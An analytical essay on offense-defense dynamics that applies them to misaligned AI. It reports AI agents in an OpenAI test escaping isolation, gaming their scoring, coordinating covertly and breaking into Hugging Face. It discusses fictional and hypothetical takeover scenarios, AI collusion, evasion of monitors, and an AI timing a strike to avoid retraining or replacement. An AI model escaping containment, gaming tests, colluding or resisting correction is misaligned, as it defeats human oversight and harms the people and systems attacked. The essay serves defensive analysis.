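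This is some comfort against an attacker with one idea, but much less against one with many. If a new method has only a 20 percent chance of working, an attacker with ten different ones has an 89 percent chance that at least one works, as long as they fail for unrelated reasons and an early failure doesn't end the campaign. A very capable attacker could also practice in private on a copy of the target's software until the method worked. Rehearsing against a whole company or government would be much harder, because the attacker can't copy the people, whose reactions often ruin a plan.

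Defenders can also invent things and surprise attackers. At Midway, the Japanese expected to spring an ambush but lost to an enemy who knew they were coming. Lohn describes defenders who prepare several configurations of their network in advance and switch between them in a crisis. An intruder might then lose access to its foothold just when it wants to use it. Because the defenders have already prepared the switch, they don't have to think faster than the attacker during the crisis.

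The size of this advantage depends on how often the attacker invents new methods and how quickly the defender answers them. If an attacker invents one new method a year and the defender takes three months to answer it, the attacker has an unanswered method for a quarter of the time. If the attacker invents one every month and the defender still takes three months, the attacker has three unanswered methods at any moment. To reduce this to one unanswered method for a quarter of the time by speed alone, the defender would have to answer each method in about a week.

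Broad defenses can have much the same effect. If one design change rules out a whole family of methods, the defender doesn't have to answer them individually. Suppose the attacker invents one method a month, and such changes block nine out of ten before their first use. The defender could then still take three months to answer each of the rest, and the attacker would have only 0.3 unanswered methods on average. The weakest assumption here is the nine out of ten, because an attacker much better at invention would study the broad defenses and work on methods they don't cover.

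## Detection and adaptation after a first attack

After seeing an attack, defenders can study it, fix the weakness it exploited and warn others, so the attacker has to find a new method. If defenders always did this in time, each new method would work only once and give the attacker no lasting advantage.

For a first attack to make defenders safer, five things have to happen in order:

1. The defender survives with enough left to respond.
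2. Someone notices the attack.
3. Someone works out what made it possible.
4. A fix exists.
5. The fix reaches the other targets before the next attempt.

Defenders can learn from a first attack only if some of them survive it. If nobody notices the attack, the attacker can repeat it unchanged for years, as spies often do. Defenders who notice the damage but mistake the cause may repair the wrong thing. A company that resets every password after a break-in gains little if the intruder came through a flaw in its router. If no fix exists, understanding the attack helps defenders predict further losses but not prevent them. A fix protects only the targets that have installed it.

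The defender's chain is therefore open to the same objection as the attacker's. If each condition holds nine times in ten, given the ones before it, all five hold only 59 percent of the time. But as long as the first condition holds, a defender who fails to learn from one attack usually gets another chance when the next one comes.

### The arithmetic of being caught

Detection also helps defenders by cutting a campaign short. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, ends the campaign with probability d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The attacker may succeed on the first attempt, or on the second after one inconclusive attempt, and so on. The chance of ever succeeding is therefore

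p + (1 − p − d)p + (1 − p − d)²p + … = p/(p + d)

With p at 1 percent and d at 10 percent, the attacker eventually succeeds in about 9 percent of campaigns. If d is zero, an attacker with unlimited attempts is certain to succeed, however small p is.

The attacker's chance of success depends only on the ratio of p to d. An attacker who halves both, by trying less ambitious attacks that are harder to spot, still has a 9 percent chance but needs about twice as many attempts.

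An attacker's speed matters when detection depends on time instead of on the number of attempts. A door alarm may catch a burglar each time he tries the door, but a daily review of the records gives the defender one chance a day, however many attempts the attacker makes. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and each daily review has a 10 percent chance of ending the campaign. An attacker who makes one attempt a day succeeds about 9 percent of the time. This rises to about half at ten attempts a day and more than 90 percent at a hundred. Defenders who face fast automated attackers therefore lose much of the benefit of detection if it still runs at the pace of office work.

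An attacker's chance of success also depends on whether being caught ends the campaign. A burglar in prison can't try the next house, but a hacking group that loses its access to one company can turn to another. If a caught attacker can start again elsewhere nine times out of ten, only one catch in ten ends the campaign. In the original example, d then falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the attacker's eventual chance of success rises from 9 percent to 50 percent. An attacker who can always start again will eventually succeed somewhere.

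Defenders can prevent this by learning, even if nobody ever arrests the attacker. Suppose they warn one another after each catch and make repairs that halve p, from 1 percent in the first campaign to 0.5 percent in the second, and so on. An attacker who can restart forever then has only about an 18 percent chance of ever succeeding. But if the attacker learns enough from each campaign to cancel out the repairs, p stays at 1 percent and the attacker will eventually succeed. When attackers can restart freely, the outcome therefore depends mainly on which side learns more from each attempt.

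### How long defenders take to notice

Dwell time is the time between an intrusion and its discovery. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for clients. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had obtained IT jobs at the victim company.

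Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the increase largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, in which the intruders try to stay hidden for a long time. The increase therefore doesn't show that defenders became worse at spotting any particular kind of attack.

The sample consists of intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, so it also leaves out those that nobody has discovered yet, which may have the longest dwell times. In some cases, the dwell time ends without any detective work by the defender because the attackers reveal themselves. Mandiant found that attackers informed the victim in 14 percent of all cases and 44 percent of ransomware cases, since they can't collect a ransom in secret. Organizations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent in 2024, and outsiders told them in the remaining 34 percent.

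A long dwell time can also make it impossible to find out how the intruder got in. Intrusions that used Brickstorm, a program that gives intruders hidden access, lasted 393 days on average. Organizations commonly keep their activity records for only 90 days. An organization that discovers an intruder after 393 days would therefore have lost the records of the first ten months, including those of the break-in. It may remove the program without fixing the weakness that let the intruder in. Some intruders also erase records to hide what they did.

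### How long a fix takes to spread

Attackers often exploit a flaw before a fix exists. Kutscher puts exploitation at an estimated seven days before the patch, on average. This average can only include flaws that someone exploited, and most flaws are probably never exploited. A few flaws that attackers exploited long before a patch could also lengthen the average lead considerably.

According to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, the main source on what happens after a patch comes out, the median time for full patching rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025 (SecurityWeek, 2026). Organizations patched only 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38 percent. The number of listed flaws that the median organization needed to patch also grew by half.

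The 43-day median probably understates how long patching takes. If organizations patched only about a quarter of the listed flaws, a median across all of them could not yet be calculated, so the figure presumably covers only completed patches.

Verizon's sample is large but not random. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) gives its size as more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. Verizon combines data from many contributors, and this edition covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). One contributor of patching data was Tenable (2026), which sells software for finding unpatched flaws. Organizations that pay for such software probably patch faster than those that don't. Tenable also benefits commercially if slow patching is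 seen as a serious problem, though that alone doesn't make its data wrong.

Together, the two figures suggest that a flaw can stay open to attackers for about seven weeks, one before the patch is released and six after, even at an organization that eventually installs it. This is a rough estimate because it adds an average from one sample to a median from another. Still, by this estimate, an attacker who tries each target once a month would usually get at least one attempt before the patch is installed.

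The six weeks after the patch are easier to shorten, because the fix already exists and automatic updates can deliver it. To shorten the week before the patch, someone has to discover the flaw, or the attack that uses it, sooner.

### When detection comes long before the cure

In a disease outbreak, defenders may notice the problem and identify its cause long before they have a fix. About eleven months passed between the publication of the Covid-19 virus's genome and the first vaccine.

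Earlier detection alone would not have closed that gap. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week would reach most of the world's population in about half a year if nothing slowed it. Detecting it two weeks sooner might bring the vaccine forward by two weeks, but it would still arrive months too late.

Detection helps far more if it triggers a response that works immediately, such as isolating patients or handing out respirators. If such measures lengthened the doubling time to four weeks, the same outbreak would have reached only about 400,000 people after eleven months, and the vaccine could protect nearly everyone else.

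### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is useful evidence on delay because both companies have published dates and the agents' behavior had included several warning signs before the break-in.

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of their safeguards for this purpose and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet. By OpenAI's account, the agents went looking for the answers to the test instead of solving the tasks. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

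| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of this, but agents went on using an improvised message board |
| June 26 | Took control of an internal software service | A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and staff decided that the test could continue |
| July 4 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff investigated on July 5, took the service offline and closed several routes by July 6 |
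| July 8 to 13 | Got out by another route and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it with Hugging Face on July 20 |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits the company's AI-assisted monitoring with flagging the intrusion earlier that week. The company knew by then that the attacker was a system of AI agents, but not which model the agents used or whose they were.

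OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alarm of July 19 concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realized they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on July 21, ten days after the break-in began.

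People familiar with the investigation told Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that OpenAI noticed the hack only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. An OpenAI spokeswoman told them their reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not respond when asked to describe them.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. Because the intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, it also arranged for serious alarms to reach a staff member within minutes on any day. OpenAI blocked the test, cut off the agents' network access and removed the software service they had abused. By July 29, it had shut down the last known version of the research model's family. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) accepted that the new controls would slow its research.

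### Why the earlier warnings did not prevent it

OpenAI first responded seriously on July 5, 40 days after an internal team first saw agents on the internet and eight days after the June 27 alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond earlier.

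People noticed the agents three times before the attack on Hugging Face, but the formula's d stayed close to zero because nobody ended the campaign. Part of the problem was that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant that the agents were communicating.

The repairs of July 5 and 6 removed real weaknesses, but the agents found another way out on July 8, one day after the tests resumed. The research model was trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet access existed. It may have learned then that such routes could be found, though OpenAI doesn't say how much it learned from this. On July 19, agents running on a different model used material left by earlier agents to regain control of the software service. The attacking side had therefore also benefited from the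 first attacks, and in July it adapted faster than the defenders.

Bejtlich expects large incidents to be easier to notice than small ones. The case partly supports him, because the volume of the agents' activity crashed the software service on July 4 and brought in the investigators. But Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack*, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face. OpenAI overlooked most of this for 11 days, which shows that even a very large attack can go unnoticed if nobody is looking at the records of it.

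### Finding the cause and the fix

Identifying the security flaws was easier than explaining why the models behaved as they did. OpenAI reported the flaw behind the June takeover to the software's maker on July 6, ten days after the agents first used it. OpenAI blames the models' behavior on an unusual combination of impossible tasks, training to persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal.

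OpenAI also let in two outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days on the company's premises (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, within four hours agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

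The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run the models and reproduce their behavior, complete records, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. For the deepest investigations, METR also wants experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. Such work could easily take longer than the two days the agents needed to get around OpenAI's repairs.

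Safeguards on AI models can slow defenders down as well. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and then reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. It says this would usually have taken days. A defender who prepares such a model in advance would avoid this delay.

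Part of a fix seems to have existed before the attack, but it was not in use during the test. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. It also applied its automatic review system to a set of the agents' runs afterwards and found that the system would have flagged many dangerous actions. These are the company's own measurements, and a hundredfold reduction may still leave some attacks when thousands of agents are running.

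In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), other researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers can close each route that agents find but can't yet remove the reason agents look for one, so detection has to succeed again with every new model.

The incident was also fairly easy to survive because the agents were looking for test answers and OpenAI could turn them off once it knew they were its own. An attacker trying to destroy data would have had about two days inside Hugging Face to do it, and one running on computers outside OpenAI's control could have continued after Hugging Face identified it.

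### Attacks that leave no second chance

Defenders in computer security have usually been able to assume they will survive an attack. Lohn reports that many scholars regard the effects of cyberattacks as historically small and reversible, although he adds that this view may undervalue stolen information. Criminals have started to deliberately prevent recovery. Mandiant describes ransomware groups that find and destroy a company's backups, and the systems it would use to rebuild, before demanding money. It recommends keeping recovery copies in a separate environment that would survive the loss of everything else.

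Other companies can learn from an attack even if the victim never recovers. If an attack bankrupts one hospital and investigators publish the cause, a thousand other hospitals can fix the same flaw. The first condition then holds for hospitals as a group, though not for the victim.

That reasoning fails when one attack defeats all the defenders at once. otto.barten and Martin point out that, by definition, humans can't stop an AI after a takeover. Faster detection or patching wouldn't help after that point. The defenders would have to succeed the first time, or at least learn what they need from attacks that fall short of a takeover.

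The usual reply is that an attack on this scale needs earlier steps that someone could notice. otto.barten and Martin describe two takeover scenarios. In the slower one, the AI first makes itself useful throughout the economy, hides its aims and gains control of factories or robots. In the faster one, an AI with limited foresight attacks infrastructure soon after its development, perhaps before it is strong enough to win. Defenders would have more time to notice the slower takeover, but its signs would be less obvious than those of a sudden attack. They would have little time to respond to a sudden attack, but if it failed, it would be hard to miss and would warn everyone.

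If one serious incident in a thousand were irrecoverable, and incidents came in random order, defenders would have a 90 percent chance of seeing at least 100 recoverable ones first. But an attacker who plans ahead doesn't choose the order at random, and can avoid small attacks that would teach the defenders something, or disguise them as ordinary crime or malfunction. The reply that defenders can adapt after a first attack is therefore more convincing for attackers who are careless, or who can't coordinate with others, than for a single patient one.

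Defenders also need time to act on what they notice. In many ransomware attacks, one group makes a minor intrusion and passes its access to a second group that does the real damage. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first intrusion still provides a warning, but no human can investigate it in 22 seconds. Defenders would have to respond to minor alarms automatically, before knowing how serious the alarms are, and accept the disruption this causes when most turn out to be harmless.

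Noticing something is much easier than recognizing its importance. If a large attack has five preliminary steps and defenders have a 30 percent chance of noticing each one, they have an 83 percent chance of noticing at least one. If each discovery has only a one-in-three chance of leading them to stop the attack, their chance of stopping it is 41 percent.

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators calls the Hugging Face incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Nobody can test this opinion in advance, but defenders who wait for a clearer warning are betting that it is wrong. OpenAI had two weeks between the alarm of June 27 and the break-in at Hugging Face, plenty of time to stop a test. The staff who investigated the alarm correctly traced it to the agents but saw no need to stop them.

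## The arguments applied to a misaligned AI facing human defenders with AI tools

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on computers it controlled and their only goal was to get the answers to a test. A misaligned AI seeking lasting control would be harder to stop. It might be a single system or thousands of copies. The defenders would be its developer, other companies and governments, using defensive AI where they trusted it enough. Most of the structural arguments come from conflicts between people, and some change when the attacker is software.

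### Damage, takeover and a livable world

Whether one success is enough depends mainly on the AI's goal. If an AI had an independent 60 percent chance of winning each of five contests, over electricity, communications, weapons, money and data centers, it would win at least one 99 percent of the time and all five only 8 percent of the time. One win is enough for an AI that only aims to do damage, but an AI trying to take over might need all five. It would then have to hold what it had won. If humans had a 5 percent chance each month of regaining something essential, the AI would still be in control a year later in only about 4 percent of takeover attempts.

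An AI that has seized control also faces the defender's dilemma, because it has to guard every important power line and data center while humans need to find only one weak point that matters. But by then it would have some of the defender's home advantage, so the monthly risk might be lower than 5 percent.

Human conquerors usually want to live in the place they conquer, or at least tax it, but an AI might not. Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, imagines an AI that makes the air unbreathable. Humans would have to build sealed environments at enormous cost, and most would probably die anyway, while the AI might barely be affected. One successful attack would kill the people who could reverse it, so the AI would have much less to defend afterwards.

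Only an AI that can keep its power supply and computers running without human labor can take this shortcut. The number of successes a takeover requires therefore depends on how much of the economy runs without people. Until robots can do the maintenance, the AI has to control people as well as defeat them. Once they can, one sufficiently lethal weapon might be enough, and the condition of the single domain theorem becomes much easier to meet.

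One reader replied to Cullen that humans already have the technology to make the planet unfit for their present civilization. Cullen agrees, at least for nuclear weapons, but thinks this leaves open the offense-defense question of whether humans can keep an AI from seizing command of those weapons.

### What each side starts with

Humans would start with most of the money, factories and electricity. The developer would also own the hardware the AI runs on and the records of what it has done. While the AI is still inside its developer's data center, the developer can therefore search, slow down or switch off the computers the AI is using to attack.

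The cost of running the AI might limit it further. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Oxford researcher Toby Ord explains that companies increasingly improve their models by having them do more computation on each task, which makes every use more expensive. A budget of $1 million an hour would pay for ten million copies of a system that costs ten cents an hour, but only 100 copies of one that costs $10,000. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that the first AI able to attempt a takeover might not find enough computing power in the world to run the copies it needed. Ord agrees but expects prices to fall. At least for hacking, the limit already looks weak, because a successful attack on Zero Energy cost little and OpenAI was running many agents when some of them attacked Hugging Face.

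A misaligned AI's main advantage might be that the people it works for trust it. otto.barten and Martin illustrate this with LogiCore-7, an invented AI that manages logistics and has learned to increase its own control over the network. It passes its developer's safety tests. Once deployed, it copies itself into neighboring systems and calls this fault tolerance, then exploits small flaws in the control systems of partner warehouses and calls that efficiency. LogiCore-7 has a login and a plausible reason for most of what it does, so it doesn't have to break into the network and hide there as an ordinary intruder would.

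In the story, defenders catch LogiCore-7 because a separate security system notices unusual encrypted traffic and another tool notices how much computing power it uses. People then cut it off from the network. Because the story is fiction, its ending can't show that such an attack would fail. But the defenders in it relied on monitoring that the AI didn't run. If the company had put LogiCore-7 in charge of monitoring the network, the AI would have had much of the home advantage.

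Humans' early lead in resources may also be temporary. Seth Herd, commenting on the post, thinks that defenses like these could work against an AI of roughly human ability but not against one that invents and plans at a truly superhuman level. He expects them to improve safety for months or years, which might still be crucial.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

People with most of the world's resources might not need better ideas than the AI if they could copy the AI's ideas. Christiano (2019) considers this possibility in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence needs to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to do with it, because humans don't yet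 know what they want in the long run.

The reasoning builds on a result by Jessica Taylor about games in which the players divide a fixed total. If unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent, the humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry each of the 100 players can expect the same share, and humans end up with 99 percent. For example, an AI that got rich by founding a company would face 99 human groups whose own AIs could found similar companies and pay the profits to people.

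A majority can copy a minority's strategies in this way, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some strategies depend on working with others who share one's values, and a majority has more such partners.

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true. He treats it as a good enough approximation and lists eleven ways in which it could fail:

| Possible failure | Why humans could not copy the strategy | Christiano's assessment |
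| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment | Humans can build capable AI but can't make it serve them | The most important failure |
| Value drift | Later generations want different things | A fairly small worry |
| Other alignment problems | Institutions pursue agendas of their own | Real, but less serious than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | People have to stay alive, so an AI can threaten them with a plague | Survivable, at a price most people would hate |
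| Persuasion as fragility | Whoever changes a person's mind also redirects the AI that serves that person | Easier to defend against than physical threats, but cutting off contact with other people would cost much more |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to argue for than others | More important than fragility, since it matters before AI is powerful |
| Bargaining | A minority can threaten to destroy what everyone wants | Could be a big deal |
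| Recklessness | Some actors accept risks to the world that others won't | Probably not a big deal |
| Coordination | AIs with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to unite | Probably manageable |
| Simulations | Civilizations like ours may also exist in simulations, where influence could work differently | Strange, but no obvious failure |
| Other preferences | People also spend resources on the present | Mostly a one-time loss |

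In an example of the last failure, the AI devotes its whole 1 percent to gaining future influence, while humans devote only a tenth of their 99 percent. The AI then makes about 9 percent of the total investment. That is a large gain for the AI, but humans still make the other 91 percent.

Threats and human fragility are more serious in a violent conflict because they violate the premise that the players divide a fixed total. If an AI releases a plague that it can't catch, humans gain nothing by releasing one too. A threat to ruin the world works best for whoever would lose least by carrying it out. The assumption that humans can copy an AI's strategy therefore gives them more reason for confidence in a contest for money and influence than in one where the AI can gain from destruction.

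Wei Dai, who had suggested two of the failures on the list, objected that humans may not be able to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it. An AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will also do worse than one that pursues its goals without such limits. Christiano replied that people could tell the AI to acquire influence for them and keep them in control, without giving it detailed instructions. That makes copying more plausible, but people would then have to trust an AI whose strategy they may not understand.

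Christiano adds that a large coalition of humans can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. To do so, the coalition needs the power to enforce its decisions, and the law limits that power.

### Defenders who have to obey the law

Yann LeCun, an AI scientist, has argued that good AI will stop bad AI. otto.barten and Martin reply that the good AI may not be allowed to, because its owners have to obey the law and would be liable for what it did. A misaligned AI can copy itself onto any server it can hack, pay people with stolen money and manipulate others into helping.

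They describe five legal forms that a defensive AI could take. A private security company may protect its clients' systems but can do little outside them. The police have wider powers, but only on their own territory and only once someone breaks a law. An army can act abroad, but it risks starting a war and typically cannot act against its own citizens. A security service can act in secret, with similar risks if anyone discovers it. An AI could also take on the functions of a government, which raises the question of who controls that AI.

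Because of these limits, the police would have no reason to act against an AI that gained power entirely by legal means, perhaps by persuading people. They might also have no reason to act against one that never entered their territory. Even the owner might object to stopping the AI, either because they don't believe it is dangerous or because they want it to take over.

Legal delay can put defenders at a disadvantage against an attacker that copies itself. If an escaped AI doubled its number of copies every six hours, and a court took two days to let defenders enter other companies' servers, the number of copies would grow 256-fold before the defenders could start.

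By obeying the law, defenders can get things that an outlaw can't easily obtain. otto.barten and Martin mention money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. A developer can ask a rival for help, or warn the public and expect to be believed. An AI that hires people with stolen money risks discovery each time. Human criminals ignore the law too, but the police still catch many of them, partly because most people cooperate.

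The law also restricts defenders least where the AI is easiest to stop. A developer needs no court order to switch off its own model on its own machines. Legal restrictions become a problem when the AI reaches someone else's computers or when the developer refuses to act. They are therefore partly a reason to act early.

Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, but otto.barten and Martin note that looser rules could be a threat in themselves and might be hard to pass. The legal disadvantage depends on choices like these, so it isn't strictly structural, but it may still be hard to remove during a crisis.

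They also propose that defenders fill profitable parts of the economy with trustworthy AI, so that a misaligned AI has fewer ways to earn resources. They doubt that this would be enough. Filling the legal economy wouldn't stop a misaligned AI from stealing, and a takeover may need only a small economic base.

### Defensive AIs that fail together

If humans keep control of the data centers, they can run far more defensive AIs than the attacker has copies. Their numbers help much less if the defensive AIs share the attacker's goals, or if one trick fools all of them. If AI agents are as vulnerable to subversion as Lohn expects, an input that subverts one copy of a model will often work on the others.

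Shared goals would be worse than shared flaws. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that training gave a model goals that would make it side with the attacker. If a company deploys 1,000 copies of that model, there is a 10 percent chance that every copy is disloyal, because they all have the same goals. If the company instead used ten different models, each with the same 10 percent chance of being disloyal and with unrelated failures, the chance that all ten were disloyal would be one in ten billion.

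With ten different models, the chance that at least one is disloyal would rise to 65 percent. Defenders should accept that risk if the other nine can contain one bad model. If any single model has enough access to ruin everything, they would be safer using fewer models or giving each one less access.

Models from different companies may also fail in related ways, because developers train on much of the same text and use existing models to help build new ones. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes how a model secretly pursuing its own objectives while designing its successor could pass those objectives on. It concludes that one misaligned model could compromise a whole line of increasingly powerful ones. A defender who replaced an old model with its successor would then have a more capable model that was no more loyal.

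The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents running on related models can act together on a large scale. But those agents were all trying to pass the same test, so the incident is weak evidence about whether a defensive AI with a different task would join an attacker or report it.

otto.barten and Martin recommend work on preventing collusion, either by guarding the communication lines between AIs or by building AIs that are less inclined to collude. The need for it changes Christiano's arithmetic as well. If humans own 99 percent of the world's resources but leave half of them in the hands of AIs that would side with the attacker, they can count on only about 50 percent. Defenders would still have tools that depend on no AI's loyalty, such as a power switch that a person operates, as long as they hadn't automated those too.

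### Whether technology has upset the balance before

Optimists can point out that people have made similar predictions about earlier technologies. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues that there is little historical evidence of large shifts in the balance, even during technological revolutions, and that anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

He relies on three pieces of evidence. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have not overwhelmed the internet and no country has gained a decisive advantage in carrying them out. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. Between 1400 and 2013, the share of the world's population that died in war each year varied greatly but showed almost no long-run trend.

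Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend. An invading country must hold the territory it conquers, and hackers need to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier may therefore leave the balance of power largely unchanged.

Cullen replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the offense-defense balance. The balance usually applies to a particular pair of opponents and a particular territory, while the death rate covers the whole world. Theorists expect more wars when offense has the advantage but longer wars when defense does, and long wars, like the First World War, can kill more people. So deaths could stay level even if the balance changed a great deal. Cullen thinks changes in territory would be better evidence. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, which suggests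 that the strongest powers have gradually become better at taking or holding it.

The other two trends also have weaknesses. People put valuable things online only if they expect to be able to protect them, so stable losses may reflect their caution as much as the state of the technology. The record of biological attacks is too short to infer much from it about rare disasters. If the annual chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent, the chance of a decade without one is 90 percent. If cheap sequencing had tripled the annual risk, that chance would still be 74 percent.

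Military historians also describe more change than Tabarrok does. A 2021 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, says the balance between attack and defense has shifted constantly through history, and it looks for examples in tactics. Both accounts could be right if generals adapt to each shift before it changes the overall number of deaths. Garfinkel and Dafoe give another reason to doubt that the balance is constant. In their models, rising investment favors attackers until defenders approach saturation.

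Even if the balance between attack and defense were perfectly stable on average, humans might not be safe from an AI. Cullen argues that a takeover needs only a temporary advantage, provided it lasts long enough for the AI to win permanently. Many states have conquered or destroyed their neighbors while they had such an advantage. The winners later had to defend themselves, but that did not help the states they had already defeated.

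Tabarrok's explanation for the stability may also fail for AI. A state that invents a weapon has to expect its rivals to copy it, so the state has reason to look for a defense. An AI might not need a defense if its weapon harms only living things, or if humans can't understand or operate the weapon. Cullen adds that the AI could disempower humans before they had time to copy it.

Cullen notes that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600, even though the average shows no trend. A reader suggested that this was partly because wars once stayed local, while a world war involves much of the planet at once, and Cullen called this a good point. This explanation weakens the case that weapons caused the increase, but an AI takeover would also be a single conflict that reaches everyone.

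Tabarrok's follow-up, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, argues that forecasters overestimate the harm from new weapons because they assume defenders won't adapt. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any defense that costs less than the ships it saves. Similarly, accurate rifles led the American Secret Service to adopt armored cars and bulletproof glass.

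One reader objected that this assumes there will be a defense that costs less than the loss. Another argued that the balance between attackers and defenders recovers from slow changes, but that a fast and large shift can let one side win before the other adapts. For AI, the main disagreement is over this second point. In Tabarrok's examples, people adapted when they saw the danger, had time to respond and survived to do it. A president who survives an assassination attempt can order a stronger car, but humans would be unable to respond after an AI takeover.

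### Striking early or waiting

How much warning defenders get depends partly on whether the AI strikes early or waits. It might wait because AI's capabilities keep growing, which should give later attempts better odds. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that clear warnings are unlikely. It points to warning signs that already exist, including a version of OpenAI's o1 model that tried to overwrite its successor.

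*Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that waiting may be dangerous for the AI. Further training could change its goals, and its developer could replace it with another model, so any particular AI may have only months left even as AI in general gets stronger. otto.barten and Martin quote Ord's view that such a model may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us".

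A misaligned AI's best time to strike depends on whether its chance of success rises faster than its chance of surviving with the same goals falls. Suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of taking over today, and this chance doubles every six months until it reaches 80 percent in two years. Waiting the full two years is better than striking now if the risk that retraining or replacement removes its goals is below 50 percent in each half-year. At a 30 percent risk, waiting gives the AI a 19 percent chance overall, while at a 60 percent risk it gives only a 2 percent chance, less than the 5 percent it has today.

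This calculation changes if the AI's successors inherit its goals. The AI then loses little by being replaced and can leave the attack to a stronger model. Inherited goals would therefore make attackers more patient, as well as undermining defensive AI. Replacing models faster could provoke early, weak attacks, but only if each new model has different goals.

An AI might also strike too early by mistake. otto.barten and Martin suggest it could be overconfident, misunderstand its situation or pursue some smaller goal that doesn't require taking over the world. One reader of *Can the AI afford to wait* expected some systems to break out early whether or not it was rational. Another replied that a system with even a 5 percent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably reason well, although weaker systems might act recklessly before one that capable exists.

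If AIs differ in how they judge their odds of success, the ones that overestimate them will tend to strike first, so the first attempts will probably fail. Defenders would still be in danger if many AIs tried. If 20 different AIs each made one independent attempt with a 5 percent chance of success, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeded, unless humans learned from the failures.

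Conflict may also be worse for both sides than a deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model from the study of war to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. Let p be the AI's chance of winning and d the share of the disputed resources that fighting would destroy. If they fight, the AI can expect a share of p(1 − d) and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). With even odds and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each side expects 40 percent, so both would prefer any deal that gave each side more.

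No deal is possible if both sides are too optimistic about winning. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance, each demands at least 56 percent, and the demands add up to 112 percent. Goldstein thinks such disagreement about the odds is especially likely here because AI capabilities are hard to measure, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and many people may assume that AI will always be obedient.

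A bargain would also have to survive changes in power. If humans expect AI to become much stronger, they can't be sure it will keep promises it makes now, so they have a reason to act first. The AI may foresee this and strike before they do. An agreement about an off switch is particularly difficult because accepting the switch weakens the AI in every later dispute.

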